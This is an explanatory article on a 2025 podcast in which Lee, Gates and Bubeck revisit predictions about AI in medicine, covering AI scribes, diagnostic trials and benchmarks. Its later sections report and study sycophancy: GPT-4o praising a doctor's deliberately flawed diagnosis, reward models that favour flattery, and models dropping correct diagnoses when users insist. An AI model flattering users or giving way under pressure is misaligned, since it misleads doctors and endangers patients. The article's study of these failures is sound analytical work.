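# Peter Lee's 2025 podcast conversation with Bill Gates and Sébastien Bubeck on AI in medicine

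## Who were the three speakers, and what had they seen of GPT-4 before the public did?

*How AI is reshaping the future of healthcare and medical research* is a podcast episode in which Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, talks with Bill Gates and Sébastien Bubeck about artificial intelligence in medicine. It came out on 12 June 2025 as the seventh of eleven episodes in Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, which ran from March to August that year. Gates co-founded Microsoft and chairs the Gates Foundation, a philanthropy that works on global health. Bubeck, a machine learning theorist, had been a vice president of AI at Microsoft and was by then a research lead at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

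The series revisits *The AI Revolution in Medicine: GPT-4 and Beyond*, a book Lee wrote with Carey Goldberg, a medical journalist, and Isaac Kohane, a doctor who chairs Harvard's department of biomedical informatics. It appeared in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word from the words before it. It answers questions and writes by predicting one word at a time, adding each word to the text before predicting the next.

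Lee and his co-authors wrote their book while GPT-4 was still secret, so they had no hospital use to report. They speculated, and they included two invented scenes. In one, a young doctor consults GPT-4 on her phone as a patient crashes. In the other, a 90-year-old woman with several chronic illnesses lives alone with an AI aide. According to Microsoft Research's transcript of the podcast, Lee told his guests that "we didn't know what we were talking about" and that he and his co-authors "just made a bunch of guesses". He wanted Gates and Bubeck to help him judge those guesses after two years of real use. Bubeck had helped with the book, and Gates had reviewed and endorsed it.

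The three speakers recorded the conversation about six weeks before its publication. Lee mentioned that a new version of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had begun flattering its users "last week", and Bubeck replied that OpenAI had already withdrawn it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates that release to 25 April and the start of the withdrawal to 28 April. The three therefore spoke at the very end of April or the beginning of May 2025, and their remarks about the present state of AI refer to that time.

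The conversation returns throughout to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces as if they were fact. When GPT-4 came out, Fortune (2023) reported OpenAI's figure that the model was 40% more likely than its predecessor to give factual answers, and warned that it still sometimes invented information. In an interview that month for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck distinguished two kinds of hallucination. In the first, the model is given a text, such as an article to summarise, and adds something that the text does not contain. A second copy of GPT-4 could usually catch this by comparing the output with the text, and Bubeck expected a full solution soon. In the second, there is no text to compare with. For example, his team asked GPT-4 where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, and it answered gate C2 instead of B3. Nobody yet knew how to fix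 errors of this kind. The difference matters in medicine because software that drafts a note from a recorded visit has a source to check against, while a chatbot answering a question about a rash may have none.

### Three first encounters

Lee opened by asking his guests when they had first felt that something important was happening. Gates had been visiting OpenAI since soon after its founding, and had seen its early language models, a robot arm and a program that played the video game Dota. He did not expect much from the language models, even when they reached GPT-3. He doubted that they could learn from a biology book as a person does, well enough to pass a test and then use the knowledge to create new medicines. So he challenged OpenAI to get a five, the top mark, on the advanced placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. About six months later,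 he said, the company brought an early GPT-4 to a dinner at his house, and it answered most of the questions very well.

Gates has told this story several times, with different dates. In his 2023 essay, *The Age of AI has Begun*, he wrote that he set the challenge in mid-2022, expecting the work to take two or three years, and saw the demonstration in September, "just a few months" later. Business Insider, reporting on a conversation in Gates's podcast, put the demonstration in August, after two months of development. The accounts agree in substance, but the essay is more detailed. The model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and then answered six open-ended ones, and an outside expert scored the whole exam a five. Someone then asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its answer was better than most people in the room would have given.

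Gates recalled on the podcast that when the model got a question wrong, the people at the table kept assuming the mistake was theirs, because everything else had gone so well. The model's error turned out to be in arithmetic or something close to it, a weak point of those early models.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has given an account that supports Gates's claim that he began as a doubter. Nadella recalled Gates telling him that Nadella would burn the billion dollars he planned to put into OpenAI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*. Gates's doubts were also technical. In an early-2023 Forbes interview that Glasp excerpts, he said he had told OpenAI that its models would need explicit ways of representing knowledge, along with symbolic logic. An LLM instead stores knowledge implicitly, across the many numbers adjusted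 in training. In 2025 Gates still found it "a bit weird" that this worked when nobody could point to where the model keeps a president's birthday.

GPT-3 had struck Bubeck as a skilful mimic of the web. In 2021, OpenAI announced DALL-E, a program that makes images from written descriptions, and showed what it produced when asked for an avocado chair. Bubeck saw the way it merged the two ideas as a first sign of understanding. But he was still sure that such systems could not reason, and he set out to prove it mathematically.

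His target was the autoregressive transformer, the type of program that includes the GPT models. A transformer is a neural network that works out how each word in a passage bears on the others. An autoregressive one produces its output one piece at a time, basing each new piece on those before it, and cannot go back to revise. A mathematician might suspect a limit there, since working out a proof usually involves planning ahead and abandoning bad starts. After a year, Bubeck had a result he thought worth showing to Gates and Lee, and he brought them an example of something he thought no LLM would ever do. Gates, who had recently had the OpenAI team to dinner, suggested trying the example on the new model, GPT-4. It solved the problem on the spot, which Bubeck said changed his life.

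He did not say what the example was. In March 2023, when the events were fresher, he had told a different story, in which the mathematical puzzles left him unsure because the answers might have been somewhere on the internet. He was won over when he got up one night and asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. It wrote a program that drew a crude but recognisable animal with a horn, a tail and legs, and he was confident that nobody had ever posted such a thing online. The two accounts are compatible, since he could have been shaken on one day and persuaded on another, but the neater story of one puzzle overturning a year's work is the later one.

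Lee first heard about GPT-4 from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, and did not believe their account of what it could do. In the introductory episode of *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, he recalled being annoyed at colleagues he thought had been fooled, then worried that Microsoft was about to bet heavily on it. Using it himself changed his mind. He once gave GPT-4 Kohane's article about caring for his elderly mother and asked it to play Kohane in a conversation with her. It refused and responded that Kohane and his mother deserved better.

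Lee was most interested in medicine. He tested the model on the first two steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, along with many other tests, and wrote a report of a couple of hundred pages on the results. The work took about a week, during which he hardly slept. Very few people were allowed to know that the model existed, so he sent the report to Gates and Bubeck. Many of its examples appeared in the book.

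Bubeck's account could refute the claim that no LLM can ever solve a certain problem, because one success is enough, however often the model fails elsewhere. (We would still want to know that the model had worked the answer out and not seen it in training, which is hard to check when the problem is not public.) The account is much weaker evidence of reliability, since a model that solves a type of problem only one time in twenty could still succeed in a demonstration. Gates's exam is better evidence because we know how many questions the model attempted. If those 60 questions were a fair sample of their kind, a score of 59 suggests a true success rate between about 91% and just under 100%. A clinic would care a great deal whether the model made nine errors in a hundred or almost none.

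### The "Sparks" paper

Lee's report stayed private, but a study led by Bubeck, with Lee among the co-authors, was released in March 2023. The 155-page *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* presented GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) summarizes the evidence as GPT-4's ability to solve new and difficult tasks in fields as different as mathematics, law and medicine.

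Most of that evidence consisted of worked examples. Cade Metz described several in a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted. The researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs in rows on the book and resting the laptop on top. They deleted the horn from the unicorn program and asked for a unicorn again, and GPT-4 restored the horn. For a medical task, they asked it to write a program that judges a person's risk of diabetes from age, sex, weight, height and blood test results.

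Critics objected mainly that nobody else could check the work. The team had used an early version of GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. An outsider who repeated a test and got a worse answer therefore could not tell whether the original result was wrong. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Metz that big companies were using the research paper format for publicity, and noted that the researchers themselves had called their approach subjective and informal. Gary Marcus, a scientist and longstanding critic of such claims, argued that because the training data was secret, no one could tell whether GPT-4 was handling new problems or repeating old ones, so the central claim could not be tested. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in the Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others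 Call It a Mirage* (2023), thought the paper showed interesting phenomena but also made "some really over-the-top claims".

Marcus was troubled that he did not know what GPT-4 had read. Bubeck did not know either, and he defended the informal method on that basis. GPT-4 might have seen every standard benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems), and most were too easy for it anyway. Bubeck concluded that the only fair test was a question nobody had asked before, followed by a conversation about the answer. That is a reasonable reply to the worry about memorised answers, and the missing horn is a good example of such a question, but it doesn't address the complaint about reproducibility. Bubeck and Lee told Metz that they had been unsure how to describe what they saw, and chose "Sparks" for the title because they thought it would capture other researchers'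 imagination.

Like the dinner-table stories, the paper showed many things that GPT-4 could do at least once, but not how reliably it could do them. Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, told Metz that the behaviours were "not always consistent", and a doctor deciding whether to rely on the model would have needed to know how inconsistent they were.

### Interests and omissions

All three speakers had reasons to want medicine to adopt AI. Lee runs research at Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by the time Metz wrote, and he had published an optimistic book. Bubeck works for OpenAI, and he said "we" when describing its withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o. Before that he had spent a decade at Microsoft Research, according to the Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck*. Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020, but he told Alex Konrad of Forbes in early 2023 that he still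 gave about a tenth of his time to its product teams. His foundation has a charitable interest. It pays for trials of health AI in Africa, and Gates hopes that such tools will give medical advice to people who never see a doctor. These interests don't make the three wrong, and all of them describe having started out as sceptics, but none had a professional reason to argue against adoption, and none is a practising doctor.

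The talk moves quickly from paperwork and note-taking to health care in poor countries, then to the lack of good tests for medical AI, models that flatter their users, and whether a medical model needs special training. The last part covers scientific discovery, the future of doctors and each man's predictions. Regulation comes up only briefly. Nobody discusses who may see a patient's data once an AI system has listened to the visit, whether the models serve some groups of patients worse than others, or who is legally liable when a doctor follows bad advice from an AI system. Lee said near the end that he had about three hours of material and little time left, which may explain some of these gaps. An earlier episode, released on 1 May 2025 with guests from medicine, bioethics and health policy, covered laws, ethics and bias.

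## What did the 2023 book get right and wrong about everyday clinical work?

Lee began the episode with the book's two invented scenes. He said the one about the young doctor's emergency "isn't so fictional after all", because most doctors now seemed to use AI in their clinical work at least occasionally. He called the scene about the 90-year-old with the AI aide closer to science fiction. He said medicine was on the verge of a new way of delivering care, but that the future was "still very much open".

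Surveys partly support the first verdict. *Patient perspective on AI scribes* (Baum, 2026) cites an American Medical Association finding that 66% of US physicians used some form of AI in their practice in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. That could include doctors who have never asked a chatbot about a patient. Two trials of AI-assisted diagnosis give a narrower measure. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported that eight of its 50 doctors used an LLM every week at the end of 2023. In a follow-up about a year later, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 27 of 70 doctors used one weekly. Doctors who volunteer for such studies are probably keener on AI than most, but that applies to both groups.

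The scene also had a real counterpart. Sara Murray, the chief health AI officer at the University of California, San Francisco, told Lee in an earlier episode that she gives ChatGPT complex cases on her rounds and asks what else she should consider. When Lee and his co-authors discussed this in the first of their two roundtables in the series, Goldberg was pleased that her scene had come true, but troubled that Murray, like the fictional doctor, was using the chatbot on her own initiative and not as normal practice at her hospital. Kohane saw the same split everywhere between hospitals, which have to review each new tool slowly, and their doctors, who meanwhile use chatbots on their phones.

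Nobody claimed that the second scene had come true. Goldberg called the shortage of good AI products for patients "by far the most frustrating thing". Kohane still thought the scene was one of the book's better ideas, because the aide coordinates the woman's various services, which medicine often fails to do.

At the end of the episode, Lee said the book's most fundamental prediction, that AI would find its way into medical practice, had come true, "maybe in different ways than we expected". Almost any use of AI in medicine would have fulfilled that prediction. Lee also told Bubeck that the book had overlooked AI's use of medical images, video and biological data such as proteins and cells, and Goldberg agreed at the roundtable that they had "totally missed" this. Bubeck said he had underestimated what he called management overhead, the work of teaching people to use the new systems, and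 he blamed it for the slow adoption of AI.

In the final roundtable, also from Microsoft Research, Lee conceded that the book had been "maybe even fixated" on the individual doctor, nurse or patient, and that he had never stepped back to think about the whole team. Kohane gave the example of a patient who receives an expensive heart transplant, goes home without blood thinners and has a stroke, which a better surgeon would not have prevented. Lee had seen something similar at Microsoft, where individual programmers became 20 to 30% more productive with AI but a team of 25 gained much less. Goldberg said she knew of no sign yet that AI was shortening anyone's path through the health system.

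### Paperwork

The book predicted that AI would first take over clerical work. Lee admitted that this was a safe prediction, because many clinics already employed human scribes and some companies had people in India listening to visits by phone. He was surprised that hospitals paid for the software, since it did not bring in more revenue.

The main product is the AI scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the doctor's note. Gates said that AI should be used in every visit to transcribe the conversation, help with the paperwork and suggest diagnoses or treatments, with the doctor making the final decision. Afterwards, it should answer questions from the patient's family and make follow-up calls, alerting the doctor when necessary. He thought this was all "ready for prime time" and did not understand why hospitals were so slow to adopt it.

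Lee was less sure about automating the note. Doctors do some of their thinking about a patient as they write, a point he had taken from Seth Hain of Epic, a company that makes electronic health records. A doctor who only approves a finished draft might skip that thinking. Gates conceded that, at this stage, the doctor should still write the conclusions and summary. Kohane instead wanted the scribe to ask questions like those he remembered from clinic conferences, where doctors reviewed the afternoon's cases and challenged each other's decisions.

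The line Gates draws is hard to maintain in practice, because AI scribes already draft the parts of the note that contain decisions. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which one draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan, and another stated an improper dose of a medicine.

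### Errors in AI-written notes

Bubeck recalled that two years earlier the idea of an AI scribe had sounded "borderline dangerous" because of hallucinations. He said it was now mostly working, and that while hallucinations were not fully solved in general, "in the case of the closed system, they are". He presumably meant a system with a source to check against, such as the recording of a visit.

The Davis pilot is a direct test of this claim. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and graded 356 of them. They found hallucinations in 11.5% of the graded notes, real statements that were wrongly included or misattributed in 9.3%, and omissions of something the doctor would have written down in 18%. Some notes had more than one kind of error. Most errors were minor, but the doctors judged that 5.3% of the graded notes contained one that could cause serious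 harm if nobody corrected it. The doctors had volunteered and were grading drafts from their own visits, usually a few hours later, so they may have missed some errors.

Error rates per sentence look much smaller. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from LLM-written clinical notes, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment. But notes have many sentences, so if hallucinations occurred at random, about a quarter of twenty-sentence notes would contain at least one.

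The worst results come from the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Before approving 20 AI scribes, the province's purchasing agency tested them on two conversations between health workers and patients. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, nine made up information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one conversation. Two conversations are too few to estimate an error rate in daily use. The tests were also several years old, as the consultant Will Falk objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), and newer systems are better.

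Newer systems still make mistakes, though, and some are hard to catch by checking for invented content. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a case from tests of three commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues published in August 2026. A clinician suggested a thumb splint, then decided on a wrist brace instead, but one scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. The clinician had mentioned a splint, so the error was in how the software interpreted the conversation. Bubeck's "mostly working" was a fair description of scribes in 2025, but "solved" was not.

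A human scribe is not a perfect standard either. After a dermatologist froze a growth off Lee's cheek, Lee read the visit note and found that the human scribe had added a claim that the growth stopped him from safely wearing a COVID mask. Nobody had discussed this, but it qualified the treatment for full reimbursement. Lee suspected an AI scribe would not have added the claim. Kohane agreed, for now, but expected hospitals that were losing money to want AI that would add such claims.

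All of this makes the doctor's review important. According to CP24 (2026), Ontario did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked an AI-written note, and the auditor recommended that the software require this confirmation. The minister responsible replied that doctors still make the final decisions on prescriptions. Gates relies on the same safeguard, which works only if doctors read the draft. In the Davis pilot, doctors left 14.9% of notes unedited. They may not have been careless, since two-thirds of the graded notes had no errors, but the figure doesn't show whether they read the notes closely.

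### How much time do scribes save?

At the first roundtable, Kohane said he had never seen doctors adopt a technology faster than AI scribes. He said they liked being able to look at the patient instead of a screen, and that saving time wasn't the reason. Goldberg disagreed about the time, because doctors had told her that scribes cut down on "pajama time", the hours they spend finishing notes at home.

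Randomised trials have since mostly supported Kohane. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Doctors with a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, which could easily have been chance. Both scribe groups reported less stress and exhaustion, although the researchers wanted larger trials to confirm this. Both also said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". In a smaller trial with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, a scribe from the company Abridge also reduced exhaustion but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment, according to Consultant360.

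The Los Angeles doctors used their scribes in only about a third of visits, so the averages understate what a frequent user might gain. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports a much larger comparison, published in 2026, of more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,770 who did not. Adopters spent 16 minutes less per day on documentation, a fall of 10%. Those who used the scribe in over half of their visits had about three times the reduction, but only 32% of adopters used it that often. The clinicians were not randomly assigned, and frequent users may have been those whose work best suited the software. Time spent on records outside working hours did not differ significantly between the two groups, which counts against Goldberg's pajama-time stories.

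Her doctors were probably sincere. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors reported saving hours each week outside clinic time, but computer logs showed that the heaviest users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day writing notes. Kohane offered another explanation for weak trial results. He argued that doctors check each draft meticulously when they know researchers are watching, and would check less in ordinary use. He may be right, but then part of the extra time saved would come from skipping the review that keeps errors out of the record. Scribes may also leave more to read, since a study summarised in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) linked their use to longer notes as well as less time writing them.

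Even hospitals that had bought the software were therefore still some way from Gates's vision of an AI at every visit. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that thousands of American health facilities have AI scribes.

Lee said on the podcast that the most common use of AI so far seemed to be answering emails from patients. Christopher Longhurst had studied this at UC San Diego Health, which worked with Epic and Microsoft to build GPT into its records system. The AI's drafts were friendlier and more detailed than doctors' own replies. They also helped when a tired doctor received a rude message and felt like being rude back. But Longhurst found that the drafts didn't clearly save time once doctors reviewed them as they were supposed to, which puzzled both Lee and Goldberg.

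### Doctors with a chatbot

Bubeck cited a recent study of diagnosis in which, he said, doctors alone were around 75% accurate, ChatGPT alone was 90% accurate, and doctors using ChatGPT were only 80% accurate. He concluded that "intelligence alone is not enough" and that how doctors interact with the model matters at least as much.

He appears to have been recalling the trial by Goh and colleagues. They gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, based on real patients but never published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. All of the doctors could use their usual resources, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. For each case, a doctor wrote down three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers.

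The median score was 74% for doctors without ChatGPT and 76% for doctors with it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. ChatGPT alone scored 92%. Bubeck's figures are roughly right, but he described a 2-point difference that might be chance as a 5-point gain. He also called the scores accuracy, though they mostly measure the quality of the reasoning. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

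There is reason for some caution about the 92% too. It comes from three attempts at the six cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, while the doctors had no training in writing prompts. A human had also already collected and organised the facts of each case, which is a large part of diagnosis. The doctors with ChatGPT took nearly nine minutes per case, far more time than the young doctor in the book had.

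Goh and colleagues did not test why the doctors gained so little. Bubeck blamed the need to type prompts. Kohane similarly said at the final roundtable that giving the model all the relevant context takes a lot of mental effort and interrupts the doctor's own thinking. Doctors may also have ignored correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

Everett and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first trial, tried to fix the problem by changing the workflow. They used the same cases, scoring and model, GPT-4, but gave it standing instructions. The doctor pasted in the whole case, and the doctor and the model each made their own assessment. The model then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. The model made its assessment first in one group and second in the other.

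Doctors scored 85% on average when the model answered first and 82% when it answered second, against 75% with conventional resources. The 75% is the second group's average before those doctors saw the model's answers. Comparing 85% with 75% therefore compares randomly assigned groups, but the rise from 75% to 82% is a change in the same doctors' scores, and some of it may have come from simply looking at the case again.

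Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the better result, and this is probably most of the explanation. A better model or more able doctors would not explain it, since ChatGPT alone and doctors alone each scored about the same in both trials. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to either ordinary ChatGPT or the customised version, and the doctors in the second trial had more experience with AI and had watched a live demonstration. The design also had drawbacks. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the model's assessment, though scores rose in 52. The doctor's answer also influenced the model's. In a sample of cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them first, and 3% when it answered first.

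In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers in Pakistan gave 60 doctors a course on AI, including the uses and limits of LLMs, and then had them work through up to six cases with or without an LLM. Those with the LLM scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, a far larger difference than in either American trial. Both groups took the course, so the trial measures how much an LLM helps trained doctors, not how much the training helps. Measuring the effect of training would have required a third group that used the LLM without taking the course. The low score without the LLM also left much more room for improvement than in the American trials. Even after training, doctors using the LLM scored 11.5 points lower than the LLM alone.

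As Bubeck said, the way a doctor and a model work together can matter a great deal. He specifically proposed that the AI run continuously in the background and send the doctor notifications, and he warned that doctors would learn to ignore these if they came too often. None of the three trials tested this. Everett's doctors asked for an assessment of one case at a time and had several minutes to read it, so they were very unlikely to get too many alerts. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, includes a study in which sepsis alerts increased users' workload, although the reviewers rated this evidence as very uncertain.

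The book predicted that AI would act as a second pair of eyes, especially for errors in doses, and Lee said at the first roundtable that he had expected to see much more of this by 2025. Such checking is difficult because serious mistakes are rare. Suppose a doctor places 100 orders a day, one of them dangerous, and the software flags every dangerous order but also 5% of the safe ones. The doctor gets about six alerts a day, and five are false. After a few weeks, many doctors would dismiss the real one without reading it. Kohane still thought that software would eventually check every medical order, but only if it kept false alarms down and interrupted doctors for errors that could immediately endanger a patient.

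## Would a model tell a doctor that the doctor is wrong, and how should that be tested?

Lee gives every new LLM the same test. He invents a patient and describes the results of a physical examination, sometimes with early laboratory results. He then proposes a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diagnoses that could explain the findings. He deliberately makes two mistakes in it, a textbook technical error about one of the listed diagnoses and an omission. Lee wants to know whether the model understands him, can find the errors, and is willing to tell him he is wrong. According to Microsoft Research's transcript, he said that all the good models now understood him, but that the last step "seems really hard for AI today".

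He gave no example on the podcast, so here is an invented one. A patient has sudden chest pain and breathlessness a week after knee surgery. The doctor lists a heart attack, pneumonia and a strained muscle as possible causes, and adds that a normal troponin test in the first hour rules out the heart attack. That is a technical error, because troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, can take hours to rise. The list also omits a blood clot in the lung, a well-known danger after surgery.

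When Lee tried his test on the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the model praised the creativity of his differential. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user when it should correct them. A model can also fail the test because it didn't notice the mistakes. One can check by presenting the same list as a student's work in a new conversation and asking for errors. If the model finds them there, the problem was sycophancy rather than a lack of knowledge. Lee did not mention doing this.

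### How training can reward flattery

Bubeck's explanation began with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The LLM then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In its standard form, RLHF looks for the LLM that maximises

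$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average score *r* that the reward model gives to an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The second is a penalty that grows as the probabilities the trained model, π, assigns to answers move further from those of the original model, π₀. β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original model corrects the doctor's flawed list 80% of the time and flatters the doctor 20% of the time. The reward model scores the correction 6 and the flattery 8, because the people whose choices trained it tended to like friendly answers. The correction is much more useful to the doctor, but usefulness affects the formula only through the score. The best solution multiplies the original 1-to-4 odds of flattery by *e* to the power 2/β. The trained model therefore flatters the doctor 29% of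 the time if β is 4, 65% if β is 1, and 93% if β is 0.5.

Bubeck's account of the GPT-4o update resembles the last case. "We became too good at what we were doing," he said. He said that the reward model is itself an LLM, that nobody knows why it scores one answer above another, and that training a model too hard to raise its score makes the model sycophantic.

OpenAI explained the sycophancy differently from Bubeck. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in late April 2025, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the invented example, the scores change under OpenAI's explanation, while the penalty shrinks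 under Bubeck's. Both could be true, but gentler training would help if Bubeck was right, whereas OpenAI's explanation calls for better signals. OpenAI's explanation is more specific and came after more investigation, although the company called it an early assessment.

Bubeck also said that they had discovered the link between the reward model and sycophancy "basically just now". Researchers had reported in 2023 that such models reward sycophantic answers, and OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. But the company had no test for it. Its standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Lee's test takes a few minutes and might have given those testers firmer evidence.

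### What happens when the user insists

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models respond to a patient who is sure of the wrong diagnosis. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses for 1,391 cases drawn from exam-style questions and published case reports. A simulated patient then insisted on a false diagnosis for three turns without adding new symptoms. On average, the models moved the false diagnosis to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations. The rate rose to 32.1% when the false diagnosis was a plausible alternative to the right one.

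Newer commercial models did better. When offered a plausible alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. These were the free-tier models of the two most widely used chat assistants. When the patient claimed to have a disease that does not exist, Sonnet never accepted the claim and Luna accepted it 2.8% of the time, compared with 50% for the older Gemma-3-27B.

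However, adoption rates understate how unstable the diagnoses were. When the patient suggested a plausible alternative, Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had put first. Across the nine models, the leading diagnosis changed 65% of the time when the patient expressed doubt without naming a disease. Some of those first diagnoses were wrong and should have been changed. But on the exam-style cases, Sonnet and Luna each lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy when the patient pushed a plausible but false diagnosis.

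Lee was asking about doctors. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) varied who the user claimed to be across 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After a model had answered a medical question correctly, the user contradicted it with a false claim. The model gave in 5.1% of the time to a layperson and 9.0% of the time to a self-described physician. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for the physician. When the user's first message already contained the false claim, the rates were 2.0% and 2.9%. Lee puts his errors in his first message, so a model that passes his test could still back down when he argues.

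The rate after a challenge varied widely by model, from 0.4% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the answers, including its own, but its grades agreed closely with those of human raters. The rate also varied by topic. Models gave in on 16.6% of trials about how common diseases are and who is at risk, but on only 1.8% of those asking for an overview of a disease or its likely course. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, a 2026 study of five commercial models including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, found sycophancy in 7.1% of responses. The 7.1% and 23.2% figures are not comparable because the questions and kinds of pressure were so different.

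Some LLMs, called reasoning models, are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Manoranjan and colleagues switched this reasoning off, so their results don't show whether it makes a model harder to sway. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues found in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) that reasoning models often used their reasoning to justify a wrong suggestion from someone in authority. Ping and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two models that had the verified answer in their instructions. After a challenge, the models gave in less than 2% of the time when little of their reasoning was about their own earlier answer, and about 77% of the time when over 40% of it was. This is only a correlation, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

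Manoranjan's and Ping's experiments test whether a model resists a claim that the user makes openly. Lee's omission is harder to catch in one respect, because the model has to raise a diagnosis that nobody has mentioned.

### Should models go to medical school?

Lee asked whether models would need special training for medicine. Gates wanted models used in poorer countries to be trained on African languages and dialects, and on local patterns of disease, including malaria and neglected tropical diseases. He thought both were straightforward because they would take little extra training. For a few years, models would also need reinforcement learning from "the very best humans" in medicine to teach them the right tone and when to speak up about something serious. He said people learn over a lifetime how critical or kind to be in different settings, and models lacked that experience. He hoped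 this last kind of training would be unnecessary within three years, because a model that had read about good and bad doctors would behave appropriately as soon as someone asked it to be a doctor.

Bubeck doubted that a single general model could know everything and adapt to any context once it was explained. People have general intelligence, he said, but still specialise. His own years of training in mathematics had not improved his other abilities and had probably made some worse. Lee objected that a model must see both good and bad science to tell them apart. Bubeck agreed, and said that developers should start with a broad base and specialise on top of it, which open-weight models let anyone do. Gates and Bubeck still disagreed about whether the need for specialisation would be temporary.

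Manoranjan and colleagues have some evidence on this, because two of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, share the same base and only the second has extra medical training. When the patient insisted on a plausible alternative, Gemma changed its leading diagnosis in 79.2% of conversations and MedGemma in 48.3%. MedGemma also lost much less accuracy, so the medical training helped a lot. But Qwen3.5-9B, a newer general model a third of the size, changed its diagnosis in only 39.9% of conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29.5%. For this one behaviour, better general models already outperform an older specialist model, as Gates would have predicted. A specialised version of a newer model might do better still, which would support Bubeck's view. The comparison doesn't test Gates's other requests, since the whole experiment was in English.

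### What the licensing exam leaves out

Bubeck said that the lack of a proper benchmark was slowing the use of AI in health care. He called the US Medical Licensing Examination a great test for people but a poor one for AI, because its questions are not the right ones. He wanted tests that could show whether a system was ready to diagnose patients in a limited setting, and was surprised by how slowly they were arriving.

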